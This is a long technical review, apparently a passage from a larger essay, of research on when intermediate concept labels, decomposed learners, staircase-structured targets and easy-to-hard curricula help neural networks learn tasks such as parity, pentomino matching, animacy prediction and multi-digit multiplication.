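Two candidate sets of weights give somewhat correlated labels for a single image. If that correlation is c, the products over k independent images have correlation c^k, so as k grows the candidates become almost as uncorrelated as different parities. With d = 784 pixels and the hidden constant set to one, the last factor is 0.092 for one image, 0.017 for two, 0.0041 for three and 0.0012 for four. This steady decline doesn't by itself explain why training works with two images and fails with three.

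Early in training, the image network's scores barely correlate with the true slopes. Improving the score for one image helps the product only if the scores for the other images have the right sign. As a rough estimate, if each score has a correlation of 0.1 with the true slope, every additional image divides the useful signal by about ten.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also measured the signal in the experiment by comparing the squared length of the average of h(x)g(x) with its variance across examples. They did this for the last layer of the image network, at the random starting weights. In end-to-end training with three or more images, the ratio was so small that sampling noise and the computer's rounding errors could hide the signal completely. Averaging over n examples divides the noise variance by n, so a ratio of one in a million would require about a million examples per useful step.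 The measurement covers only the start of training, but a network that gets stuck there cannot reach the later stages.

Extra labels can help even when they leave the average gradient unchanged. In another experiment, the input stands for a news item and a network divides money among k stocks. One stock is certain to rise, and the others rise or fall at random. The end-to-end gradient uses the gains and losses of all k stocks, while the decomposed gradient uses a label that names the stock certain to rise. Both have the same average, but at the start of training the end-to-end gradient has roughly k times the variance. The standard upper bound on the number of steps gradient descent needs is proportional to that variance, so with 500 stocks end-to-end training could take about 500 times as long.

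### Modules that hamper each other

Glasmachers found a similar problem when he stacked his modules on top of an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits. Each module had to pass one of ten values through a bottleneck of four units and reproduce it. The classifier alone reached about 99.3 per cent accuracy. With two modules on top, only 3 of 10 training runs produced a network that could recognise all ten digits. With three modules, one run did, and with four, none of the networks learned anything. Starting from well-tuned filters in the first layer made little difference.

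His explanation is that the gradient reaching any module depends on the weights of all the modules after it. While those weights are still random, the gradient is nearly meaningless, so no module can improve until the others have.

Glasmachers also had a simulated robot plan five moves in advance on a small map. One module, the world model, predicted the result of each move, and another chose the moves. Trained together, they solved the task in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot just turned on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Each module learned easily when trained alone, and Glasmachers suggests training the world model on random moves first, then the move selector. This adds no concept labels, since the world model learns from observed results either way, but it changes the data as well as the order of training. A robot that turns on the spot never sees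 most of the map, so part of the failure is a lack of exploration.

He describes the examples as somewhat contrived. Four-unit bottlenecks are a severe test, and engineers have found ways to keep gradients usable in much deeper networks. *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (Duan and Príncipe, 2021) mentions shortcut connections between layers as one of the advances that made it possible to train networks with thousands of layers. Shortcuts help the gradient reach earlier layers, but in the parity task the gradient contains hardly any information about the target.

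### Labels that make hard functions learnable

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that training with intermediate labels succeeds for the parity of an unknown half of d bits, which does not follow from the failure of end-to-end training. The intermediate labels are the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of those pairs, and so on up to the answer. With 32 input bits, 16 are relevant, so there are 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 labels including the answer. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one symbol at a time, learns to write these labels after the input.

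The bound on training steps grows exponentially with the number of earlier symbols that each new symbol depends on, but only polynomially with the length of the sequence. The answer depends on d/2 bits at once, but the extra labels split the problem into steps that each depend on only two earlier symbols. During training the network receives the correct earlier labels, while in the test it has to use its own. The chance of a wrong answer is then at most the sum of the steps' error rates, so 15 steps with an error rate of 0.1 per cent each give at most 1.5 per cent.

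Wies and colleagues used Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' result that gradient descent on the final answer alone stays near chance unless it takes a number of steps exponential in d. The result applies to gradient descent on exact averages. Networks with elaborate starting weights can learn parities from individual examples, but nobody would choose those weights without a particular algorithm in mind.

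Wies and colleagues then tried a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, at the size of BERT-base. Without intermediate labels, they had to raise the limit on training steps from 100,000 to 300,000 for 16 bits and to 2 million for 18 bits. At 32 bits, the model had learned nothing after more than 2 million steps. With the labels, it learned the 32-bit task easily.

The proof extends to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Such a function can be written as a logical circuit of manageable size, and labelling the output of every gate turns it into a series of small steps. Rivest and Sloan rejected this kind of help as too generous. Someone who can label every gate has nearly written the program, so the theorem matters most where labels for the steps are easier to obtain than a program that computes them. The parity result of Wies and colleagues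 uses a number of labels proportional to d, and they don't know whether a fixed number would give a similar advantage.

A different training algorithm may not help either. Joshi and colleagues studied rules that compute a weighted sum of the last d bits, write 1 if the sum passes a threshold, and repeat this T times. On the order of d² examples with final answers are enough to determine the rule to good accuracy, however large T is. But they proved that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can use such examples to do even slightly better than guessing on every such rule. The assumption, that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn, would hold if, for instance, breaking RSA encryption is hard.

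With the full chain, the same problem can be solved in polynomial time. Each bit shows whether the weighted sum fell above or below the threshold, which gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights. Fifty chains of 1,000 bits each give 50,000 inequalities, and linear programming, a standard method for solving them, finds weights that satisfy them all. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends this contrast to learners that receive examples one at a time and must predict as they go.

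The proof makes the repeated rule imitate a hard circuit. This is cumbersome, since a two-layer circuit with 10 gates and 10 inputs may become a rule with over 3,000 weights. So the theorem shows that some rules of this kind are hard to learn from final answers, but many natural ones may still be easy.

### Targets with a staircase

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, looked for structure that makes a complicated target learnable from its final value alone. Their inputs are random bits written as +1 or −1, and they compared two targets. One is the product of ten of the bits, x₁x₂…x₁₀, which is a parity in this notation. The other is the sum

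S = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀,

which they call a staircase function. It contains the same ten-bit product as its last term.

With 30 input bits, a five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly. The same network with the same settings learned nothing when trained on the single product alone. Abbe and colleagues tracked the staircase's terms during training and found that the network learned the shorter ones first and eventually learned the ten-bit product that it could not learn in isolation.

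This is because learning only some of the terms of S lowers the error, while learning only part of the single product does not. The ten terms of S are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, so a network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 10. Outputting x₁ alone lowers the error to 9, adding x₁x₂ lowers it to 8, and so on. For the single product, always outputting 0 gives an error of 1, and no function that ignores even one of the ten bits can do better.

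Each step also makes the next one easier to find. Once the network computes x₁x₂, it needs only one more bit to get x₁x₂x₃. A learner that tried the bits one by one would need at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 attempts to learn the whole staircase. To learn the single product, it might have to try all 30,045,015 ways of choosing ten bits from 30.

To a large extent, the staircase target already includes the intermediate concepts, added together into one number. No one labels the terms separately, so the network has to disentangle them, but each one contributes to the final answer. The contrast with concept supervision is therefore smaller than it first appears, because in both cases the training signal responds to partial progress. In the staircase, that signal comes through the final answer.

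Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can learn any target with this property using time and data polynomial in the number of input bits, the number of terms and the spread of their coefficients. The network's connections are not chosen to suit the target, but the proof uses an unusual training method that adjusts one unit at a time, layer by layer.

### Counting the leaps

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied a setting closer to ordinary training. They examined which targets a two-layer network can learn with a number of examples proportional to the input size d, when the target depends on a few unknown bits among the d. Their condition is that the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ meets this condition because the first four terms add one bit each and the last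 adds none. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃ and z₄ appear only in the same term. The condition is necessary, and also sufficient except in rare cases where the coefficients balance in special ways.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, then asked what happens when several new bits arrive at once. They define the leap of a target as the largest number of new bits that any term introduces, when the terms are in the most favourable order. A target with leap L should take about

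d^max(L−1, 1)

training steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each step in their analysis uses a fresh example, so this is also the number of examples. With d = 100, a leap of 1 or 2 takes on the order of 100 steps, a leap of 3 takes 10,000, and a leap of 4 takes a million.

Adding one intermediate term to the target can greatly reduce the estimated number of training steps. The product of six bits has leap 6 and should take about 10¹⁰ steps when d = 100. If the target also contains the product of the first three bits, the leap falls to 3 and the estimate to 10⁴. In a simulation with terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, the error stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned the next term.

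The general formula is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved it for one class of functions on two-layer networks, using a modified form of gradient descent. The inputs must also be independent of each other, unlike the pixels of a photograph. They expect that using each example several times would reduce the data needed to about d^(L/2) examples for leaps of 2 or more.

Even so, the formula fits the line images surprisingly well. The product of k slopes has no smaller terms, so in the idealised version its leap is k. With d = 784, the estimate is about 800 steps for either one or two images, but over 600,000 for three. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stopped end-to-end training at 20,000 steps, between the two estimates. The comparison ignores constants, and their network differs from the ones in the conjecture, so the match may be partly luck. But the formula suggests why two images were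 no harder than one, and why training collapsed with three.

### Easy data before hard data

Changing the input distribution can create a staircase where the target has none. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues pointed to earlier work on parities in which such a change makes the relevant bits correlate with the answer. The earlier example was the product of ten bits out of 30. If each bit is +1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, most inputs contain only a few −1s, and flipping one relevant bit changes the answer from its usual value.

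The mean of each bit is 0.8. The covariance between a relevant bit and the answer is 0.8⁹ × (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.048, while for an irrelevant bit it is zero. Around 2,500 examples are enough to make this difference four times as large as the sampling error. With evenly balanced bits, both covariances are zero, so comparing them can't identify the relevant bits, however many examples there are.

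A learner could therefore find the ten bits on the lopsided data and then move to balanced data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that parity is not difficult when the subset is known in advance, because the hard part is finding it. The benefit comes from the lopsided examples themselves, since reordering balanced examples would not create the missing correlation.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* relies on partial success in a similar way, since its verifier method for long problems requires a model that can already solve short blocks.

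However, joint training has an advantage over finishing one stage before starting the next. As the later layers learn, they also improve the features computed by earlier layers, which Allen-Zhu and Li call backward feature correction. Freezing the earlier layers would prevent this. Abbe and colleagues described the result in 2021 as showing that deep networks trained end to end can efficiently learn a class of layered functions on which shallower networks provably fail. These functions are sums of units in a well-behaved network with quadratic units, and their depth is at most log log n for n inputs. With base-2 logarithms, that allows only four layers for 65,536 inputs.

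### When partial solutions reduce the final error

The results on both sides fit the idea that gradient descent can find an intermediate concept without labels if computing that concept alone, even roughly, lowers the error in the final answer. If the error falls only when several concepts are right together, the training signal shrinks rapidly as the number of concepts grows, and training may work only if the concepts are labelled.

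The line images fail this condition completely. A model that has the correct slopes for all but one of the images still has only an even chance of getting the product right. With bird species, each attribute helps on its own. If wing colour divided the 200 species into ten equal groups, a model that had learned only wing colour could name the right species once in 20 attempts instead of once in 200. Beak shape would help further, with or without wing colour. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect end-to-end training to fail on birds, although attribute labels may still reduce the number of training examples needed.

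Results on photographs support this. Duan and Príncipe's survey includes a method that trains a network in separate three-layer modules, each with a temporary classifier that predicts the final category. No module receives concept labels or a gradient from later modules. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an 11-layer network trained this way reached 67.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.9 per cent for end-to-end training. This works only if the early layers can make progress on the final task before the later ones exist.

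The condition does not guarantee that the network will learn the concepts its designer intended. Relying on a shortcut, such as the sky behind the robins, also lowers the training error, and gradient descent may find whichever feature is easier to compute.

Wies and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was still unclear which tasks need decomposition for networks used in practice. Concept labels for a small sample can partly check whether a given task does. If each concept alone predicts the answer better than chance, end-to-end training has a signal to learn from at the start. If none does, pairs of concepts may still predict it, as they do for two line images, and the leap formula suggests that gradient descent can usually learn a step of that size.

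## Experiments that teach a simple concept before the full task

In theory, concept labels should help most when no single concept predicts the answer. Gülçehre and Bengio studied such a task in *Knowledge Matters* (2016, first submitted in 2013). Each 64×64-pixel image contains three pentominoes, shapes made of five connected squares. There are ten kinds of shape, and each may appear rotated or at double size. A network has to decide whether all three shapes are of the same kind.

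If every kind of shape is equally common among "yes" and "no" images, recognising one shape gives no clue to the answer. Recognising two often determines the answer, because it must be "no" if they differ. The leap formula, which is only a rough guide for images, gives this task a step of two, so gradient descent should still be able to learn it.

### Three shapes and one answer

Gülçehre and Bengio used a network with two parts. The lower part processes each of 64 blocks of the image separately and outputs 11 numbers per block, one for each kind of shape and one for an empty block. The upper part combines these outputs into a yes-or-no answer. In one version, they trained the lower part on the correct label for every block and then trained the upper part on its outputs. In the other, they trained both parts together on only the final answer. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers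 on new images. Guessing would get 50% wrong.

| Network | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part, with shape labels | 30.7 | 3.1 | 0.01 |
| Two-part, final answers only | 48.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 |
| Larger and better tuned, final answers only | – | – | 6.7 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |

Most of the generic methods, including decision trees and support vector machines, also stayed near 50 per cent at every training-set size. The two-part network did much better even without block labels, so the architecture helped by itself. Training on 40,000 images with block labels gave a lower error than training on 80,000 without them, which means the labels at least halved the number of images needed. They also added a great deal of annotation, because each image has 64 block labels as well as one final answer, although most of the block labels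 are "empty".

In another experiment, Gülçehre and Bengio replaced each block with a code for its shape. An ordinary network then quickly learned the task perfectly, so combining the shapes is the easy part. They also trained the lower part to reconstruct its input, without labels, before training on the answers. The error stayed at about 50 per cent, so training in stages helped only when the earlier stage taught the shapes.

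The network needed the block labels only briefly. After one pass through 40,000 images with these labels, it still got 39 per cent of new images wrong. Further training on the final answers alone brought the error to zero by the eighteenth pass. This fits Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' explanation for the line images, that the gradient contains too little information while the weights are still random. Once the lower part of the network roughly recognises shapes, the final answers provide enough signal to complete the training.

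Extra images were a poor substitute for teaching the simple concept first. An ordinary network with three hidden layers did no better with 320,000 images than with 40,000. The two-part network still had an error of 27.5 per cent after about a million images, each seen once. It had done better with repeated passes through 80,000 images, which suggests that the length of training also mattered, although the settings were different.

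### Later networks without shape labels

Five years after that first submission, *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (Ramapuram and Webb, 2018) solved the same task end to end. Its network had 98.5 per cent fewer weights than the large one in the table. Ramapuram and Webb used methods that had since become standard, such as batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output during training, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The network had an error of 1 per cent with 80,000 images and solved the task completely with 486,000. Even a reconstruction of the older network made progress when they trained it for over 1,000 passes.

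Shape labels were not essential, but they still saved data. On 80,000 images, the old network with labels made about one error in 10,000, while the newer one without labels made about one in 100. Better training methods had closed most of the gap. They might have improved the labelled version too, but neither study tested this.

Ramapuram and Webb then made the problem harder with a task called All-Pairs. In one version, an image contains eight symbols of up to four kinds, and the answer is "yes" if every symbol can be paired with another of the same kind. After 100 million training images, a standard 34-layer image network averaged 79 per cent accuracy over ten runs, and no run of any conventional network passed 92 per cent. The researchers confirmed that a simple network could solve the task from a count of each kind of symbol. They then built counting into the architecture of a new network,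 which adds up local matches across the whole image. It reached 100 per cent in all ten runs without any symbol labels, but did not fully solve a version with 14 symbols of seven kinds.

Settings that have nothing to do with concepts can also change how much data a network needs. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) varies richness, which is how far a network's internal features move from their random starting values during training. The basic task is to decide whether two lists of random numbers are identical. A network can do this with units that in effect subtract one list from the other, because such units output zero when the lists match. In a four-unit version, if the subtracting units count ρ times as much as the others, the network correctly rejects a fraction (2/π) arctan ρ of non-matching pairs, or about 94 per cent when ρ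 = 10.

Rich networks learned units like these on their own and generalised from few training symbols, however long the lists were. Networks whose features hardly changed during training needed more symbols as the lists got longer, at worst in proportion to the square of the length. Rich networks also generalised to new shapes in images of two pentominoes, and Tong and Pehlevan concluded that these networks did not need a curriculum. However, two shapes are easier than three, and the richest network did worst on photographs, possibly because it overfitted.

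The training algorithm can matter just as much. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained small image networks on ten same-or-different tasks, each with its own style of drawing. With ordinary training, average accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, although a two-layer network learned one or two of the styles. They then trained on exactly the same images by meta-learning, which looks for starting weights θ that work well after a short adaptation to each task. If L_t is the error on task t and α is a step size, the method minimises

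Σ_t L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ)).

A six-layer network trained this way was almost perfect on all ten styles. When Gupta and colleagues left out one style at a time, it scored about 95 per cent or better on seven of the styles and lower on the other three. No one labelled the individual shapes, but the method does group the images by style, and the network adapts to between four and ten labelled examples before it answers.

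Pretraining can also give a network useful features before it learns the full task. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, using 6,400 images of closed squiggles. Networks that started from random weights stayed at chance. A Transformer that had already learned to match photographs with captions reached 99.6 per cent on new squiggles and over 95 per cent on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. These figures are medians of five runs, one of which transferred much less well. Pretraining also used a huge number of captioned images, so the result shows that 6,400 images are enough for a network that already has good visual features.

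### Animate and inanimate actors

Treger and Ullman modelled their task on Woodward's 1998 experiments with infants. They used icons to make short sequences of simple scenes, each with two objects and an actor. The actor is either animate, such as a person, animal or hand, or inanimate, such as a book or flower. The actor moves to one of the objects, the objects swap places, and the network predicts whether the actor will next go left or right. Animate actors go to the same object as before, while inanimate actors go to the same side.

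Because the objects swap places, an animate actor that went left now goes right, while an inanimate one goes left again. The answer depends on both the type of actor and the side it went to earlier. If the data balance both, neither predicts the answer alone, so this task also requires combining two pieces of information.

In both models, an image-captioning network, BLIP, turns each frame into words such as "cake", "bag" and "girl", and a language network, BERT, uses the words to predict the movement. Treger and Ullman's "cognitive" model adds the type of actor to these words, as in "animate girl", while their "naive" model does not. To check that BERT was not relying on what it already knew about the word "animate", the researchers repeated the experiment with arbitrary binary codes and got similar results.

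They ran each experiment 15 times with newly generated sequences. The table shows average accuracy on test sequences, where guessing would give 50 per cent. "Then 640" means the networks trained on the five-frame task and then on 640 sequences of the task named in that row.

| Task | Training sequences | Cognitive model | Naive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three frames, new objects | 320 | 100 | about 80 |
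| Three frames, new objects | 1,280 | 100 | 87 |
| Five frames, new objects | 640 | nearly 100 | 58 |
| More of the same task | then 640 | 100 | 75 |
| New actors and objects | then 640 | 100 | 65 |
| Flipped layout | then 640 | nearly 100 | 68 |
| Flipped layout, new actors | then 640 | nearly 100 | about 63 |

The cognitive model also learned faster. It needed about 100 passes through the smaller three-frame set, while the naive model had levelled off well short of perfect accuracy after 1,000.

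In the five-frame task, the sequence first shows how the actor behaves when the objects swap, then presents the same actor with new objects. A network could therefore work out the actor's type from its behaviour without a label. The naive model did worse than with three frames, even though it had twice as many sequences as in the smaller three-frame set. This may be because the inference takes more steps. If the new objects also swap after the actor approaches one of them, the answer for an unfamiliar actor depends on the sides of three earlier moves and can't be predicted from only one or two of them. This is the parity of three bits, and end-to-end training failed to learn a step of this size on the line images. The longer input could also have made the task harder.

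To test decomposition, Treger and Ullman added two frames to the start of each sequence, in which an animate actor moves by itself and an inanimate one stays still. The cognitive model first learned to classify actors from these frames, reaching perfect accuracy with 320 training sequences and about 20 passes. It then learned the five-frame task with nearly perfect accuracy from 640 sequences that included the actor's type. The naive model, which received all seven frames at once, scored about 60 per cent with 640 sequences, 74 per cent with 1,280 and 85 per cent with the largest set.

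This is the paper's most useful comparison for judging data needs, because both models' inputs included the evidence for animacy. The cognitive model used 960 training sequences in total, fewer than the 1,280 the naive model used to reach 74 per cent. But the cognitive model also received 320 labels for the type of actor, which the naive model did not.

The last experiment concerned goals. Each animate actor has a favourite object, and the training data show the actor choosing it over different alternatives ten times. The cognitive model's description states the goal, as in "girl with goal cake". This model reached perfect accuracy after about 20 passes through 320 examples, and was perfect almost at once when the actors and goals were new. The naive model reached about 82 per cent on both tasks. The description nearly supplies the answer here, because the network only has to find which side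 the cake is on. The naive model also had to start at chance with new actors, because it had no information about their goals.

### What the animacy label contributes

The animacy label adds only one bit of information per actor, and it stays the same in every sequence. In the three-frame task, a single training sequence reveals an actor's type, because the correct answer shows whether the actor followed the object or repeated the side. With repeated actors, the training data therefore contained the information the naive model needed, at least in principle, but the model failed to learn it. This suggests a problem with optimisation or with the model's built-in bias towards certain rules, not simply missing data.

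However, Treger and Ullman gave the cognitive model the label in testing as well as in training, except when it learned animacy from movement. When a new actor appears, the cognitive model is told its type, while the naive model has to infer it. This is like supplying the correct wing colour for every test photograph in the bird task. The new-actor results show that the prediction rule transfers to new actors, but not that a network can recognise whether an unfamiliar actor is animate.

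Their experiments also lack a multitask control like the one Koh and colleagues ran on birds and x-rays, so the results cannot separate the value of the animacy labels from the value of learning animacy first and using it in the prediction.

The naive model wasn't strictly trained end to end either. Its BLIP stage learned to name the objects and actors from labels, so both models already had intermediate concepts, and the experiments tested the value of adding one more. Because BERT received words rather than pixels, the results also do not show how much an animacy label would help a network that learns directly from images.

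Treger and Ullman retrained both networks on the new-actor and flipped-layout tasks before measuring final accuracy, so that accuracy measures how well a network adapts. Out-of-distribution tests usually allow no retraining, so accuracy at the very start of retraining is closer to such a test. On flipped layouts, the cognitive model began retraining with higher accuracy than it had at the start of its original training, while the naive model began with about the same accuracy as the first time. This is evidence that the cognitive model transferred something useful, but the near-perfect scores came only after more training.

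Treger and Ullman chose the training settings without an exhaustive search and used the same ones for both models. Tuning roughly halved the error of Gülçehre and Bengio's network without labels, so it might also narrow the gap between these two models. Treger and Ullman also tested large vision-language models on a version of the task, but did not train them with and without the concept, so that test cannot show what the concept contributes.

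### Dividing up the learner

Human students learn many school procedures from a dozen or so practice problems. In *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues (2025) asked whether dividing a learning program into specialised parts could let it learn from as few. They used two tasks from tutoring software, fraction arithmetic and column addition of three-digit numbers. Every program filled in one box at a time and received feedback on each entry, so all of them had supervision for intermediate steps.

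Weitekamp and colleagues' decomposed learner has three parts. One searches for a formula that reproduces a worked step, such as taking the ones digit of 7 + 5. Another learns where on the page the formula applies, and the third learns when to use it. The researchers counted how many problems each program needed to bring its average error below 10 per cent.

| Learner | Fractions | Column addition |
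|---|---|---|
| Deep reinforcement learning with worked examples | 11,315 | 9,496 |
| Decision tree with worked examples | 1,944 | 7,816 |
| Formula search plus one combined "where and when" part | 17 | 270 |
| Three separate parts | 20 | 19 |
| Students | about 9–14 | – |

Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from prior knowledge. The decomposed learners started with built-in functions for adding and multiplying numbers or for extracting their digits. The reinforcement learner could not calculate a number and had to choose each one from a list, which gave it 2,702 possible actions in the fraction task. Weitekamp and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to earlier experiments in which reinforcement learners with equivalent built-in functions still needed thousands of attempts.

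The match in learning speed between students and the program is approximate and covers only the fraction task. Students arrive with some practice, so the researchers shifted the human learning curve by six problems to match the starting error of their most efficient program. Without that shift, students reached the threshold after about three to eight problems.

Comparing the two-part learner with the three-part learner is a fairer test of decomposition, since both have the built-in functions. Separating "where" from "when" made no real difference on fractions, but in column addition it reduced the number of problems needed from 270 to 19. Once the program has learned where a skill applies, it can apply what it learns in one column to all the others. When the researchers stopped it from describing the page relative to the boxes involved, it needed 38 problems. The largest saving came from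 reusing one function many times, as with the chains of thought in the theory.

### Multi-digit multiplication

Column arithmetic is also a good test for neural networks, because a program can compute every intermediate value. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small two-layer Transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. Trained only on final answers, it got about 81 per cent of the digits right but about 1 per cent of the complete answers. A 12-layer network did no better. However, they cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with two billion weights reached 95 per cent, so their result does not rule out a benefit from scale.

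The difficulty lies in the middle of the answer. Let a_i and b_j be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units. The products that belong in column k add up to

s_k = Σ a_i b_j, over all pairs with i + j = k.

Adding the carry from the previous column, r_(k−1), gives a running sum

ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1).

Each digit of the answer is the last digit of the corresponding ĉ_k, and the next carry is ĉ_k divided by 10, rounded down. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

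In the four-digit task, the middle columns combine the most products and depend on carries from all the columns before them. With ordinary training, the network learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit quickly and the third-lowest later, but it never learned the four in between, even when their errors were the only remaining source of gradient. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum in which the network has not learned to use distant digits.

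They then added the running sum as an extra training target. Small linear predictors, attached to two parts of the network's second layer, had to output ĉ_k at each answer digit. The total error was

L = L_answer + λL_sum,

where λ sets the weight of the extra target. The same two-layer network now reached 99 per cent accuracy.

This set-up is close to the multitask control that Treger and Ullman did not run, since the network does not have to compute the answer from its predicted sum. The concept labels were enough to make training succeed without a separate stage or a bottleneck. However, the concept predictors read from a layer that the answer also depends on, which probably encourages the network to use the sum. As with Wies and colleagues' circuits, a program that can label every step can already do the whole task.

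Bai and colleagues also used a method called implicit chain-of-thought, in which the training examples at first included a written calculation with partial products and running totals. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted another eight tokens from the start of the calculation, until only the question and answer remained. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy after 13 passes. Since it wrote no steps in the test, its success must come from seeing them in training rather than from extra computation while answering.

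A year later, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* that networks can learn the task fairly well without labels for the steps. They put a space between neighbouring digits and trained a six-layer Transformer on a million examples, making those with many carries more common. Three runs got 89, 80 and 78 per cent of complete answers right, compared with 1 per cent in a single run without spaces. They suggest that each space gives the network a place to work out the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. They have not yet ruled out other explanations, such as the extra computation that more positions allow.

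The spaces weaken the claim that Transformers need help with intermediate values to learn multiplication, but that help is still an advantage. Bai and colleagues reached 99 per cent with a smaller network and about a twelfth as many examples, although differences in format make the comparison inexact. In Satariyan and colleagues' own experiments, a network that wrote out its working reached 100 per cent in 13,000 training steps, while the networks that answered directly trained for 100,000.

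Easy examples can partly replace concept labels. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, a 2024 study of multiplication errors, a deeper network that wrote its answers in reverse order scored 8.7 per cent on multi-digit multiplication, and 99.9 per cent when the training data contained a larger share of simple examples. The paper's analysis suggests that these simple examples have multipliers with few non-zero digits. If so, their answers are partial products of harder problems, and the network gets feedback on parts of the calculation without anyone labelling them, much as it does with a staircase target.

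It is less clear which part to teach first. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that, in multiplication by a single digit, errors on different subtasks fell one after another during training. But *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that networks multiplying a 50-digit number by one digit learned from both ends of the answer at the same time. Networks that compared two numbers also improved simultaneously on pairs that were close together and pairs that were far apart, although a person would compare the leading digits first. An order that suits people may therefore not match the way a network learns.

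Breaking a task into steps also fails if one of the steps is still too hard. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained small networks to write out partial products, using a curriculum designed for the purpose, but they still scored zero on multi-digit multiplication. In one example, the network computed all six partial products of 983 × 43 correctly but wrote their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step, with no room for a running total.

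## Experiments that change only the order of training

Most of the staged training described so far also added something, such as shape labels, an animacy label or a larger share of easy examples. A curriculum in the strictest sense changes only the order of the examples.

Animal trainers have long worked from easy to hard. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) dates the first experiment on curricula to 1927, when dogs learned to tell visual patterns apart. It notes that animals often fail to learn a laboratory task unless it gets harder in stages. It describes the gains from curricula in machine learning as usually modest.

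### Starting small

In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The network failed when its training included complex sentences with relative clauses from the beginning, but succeeded when training started with simple sentences and the share of complex ones gradually increased. It also succeeded on the full language if Elman limited its memory early in training. He suggested that young children's limited memory might help them in the same way, and called this "starting small".

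Douglas Rohde and David Plaut disputed the result in 1999. In their experiments, similar networks learned such languages without simplified input, and holding back the complex sentences often made learning worse.

Bengio, Louradour, Collobert and Weston revived the idea in 2009 under the name curriculum learning. They taught an image network regular shapes, such as squares and circles, before irregular ones, and trained a language model on a vocabulary that grew in steps. Both models did better with the curriculum than without it. The regular shapes gave the image network extra data, but it also did better than a network trained on both sets of shapes mixed together.

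### Scores, pacing and a random-order control

By 2020 the published results conflicted, and some researchers had even reported gains from showing the hardest examples first. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested thousands of orderings in a common framework. Their curricula have two ingredients. A scoring function rates the difficulty of each example, in this case by how reliably networks trained on other images classify it correctly. A pacing function g(t) sets how many of the easiest examples are available at step t. A linear one is

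g(t) = N(b + (1 − b)t/(aT)),

up to a maximum of N, the number of training images. T is the total number of steps, b is the share of images available at the start, and a is the fraction of training after which all of them are available. With 50,000 images, b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the network starts with the 10,000 easiest images, has 35,000 halfway through, and has them all after 80 per cent of the steps.

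Pacing also changes how often the network trains on each image, because images added early are used more than those added late. Wu and colleagues therefore included a control in which the training set grows on the same schedule but the images are added in random order. If this control does as well as the curriculum, the difficulty ranking contributes nothing. They also tested ordering the images from hard to easy.

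They combined 180 pacing functions with the three orders and ran each combination three times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. Many combinations beat the average of ordinary training. But the best of several hundred noisy results will usually beat an average by luck, so they also ran ordinary training 540 times, in 180 groups of three, and used the best group as the baseline. No order or pacing function did significantly better than this baseline. On CIFAR-10, a random order had the highest average accuracy.

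Curricula helped when training was short. Easy-to-hard order beat ordinary training in runs of 1,760 steps (about five passes through the data) and 352 steps (about one pass), but hard-to-easy order did not. Curricula made no difference at 17,600 steps (about 50 passes), so the gain was in speed. At 352 steps, the random-order control also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a small set of images.

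Curricula also helped by a large margin when the researchers scrambled 20 to 80 per cent of the labels. However, the best schedules at 20 and 60 per cent effectively left out the mislabelled images. This improves final accuracy by cleaning the data, so it is little evidence about the value of learning simple things first. Wu and colleagues found the same overall pattern on larger collections of food photographs.

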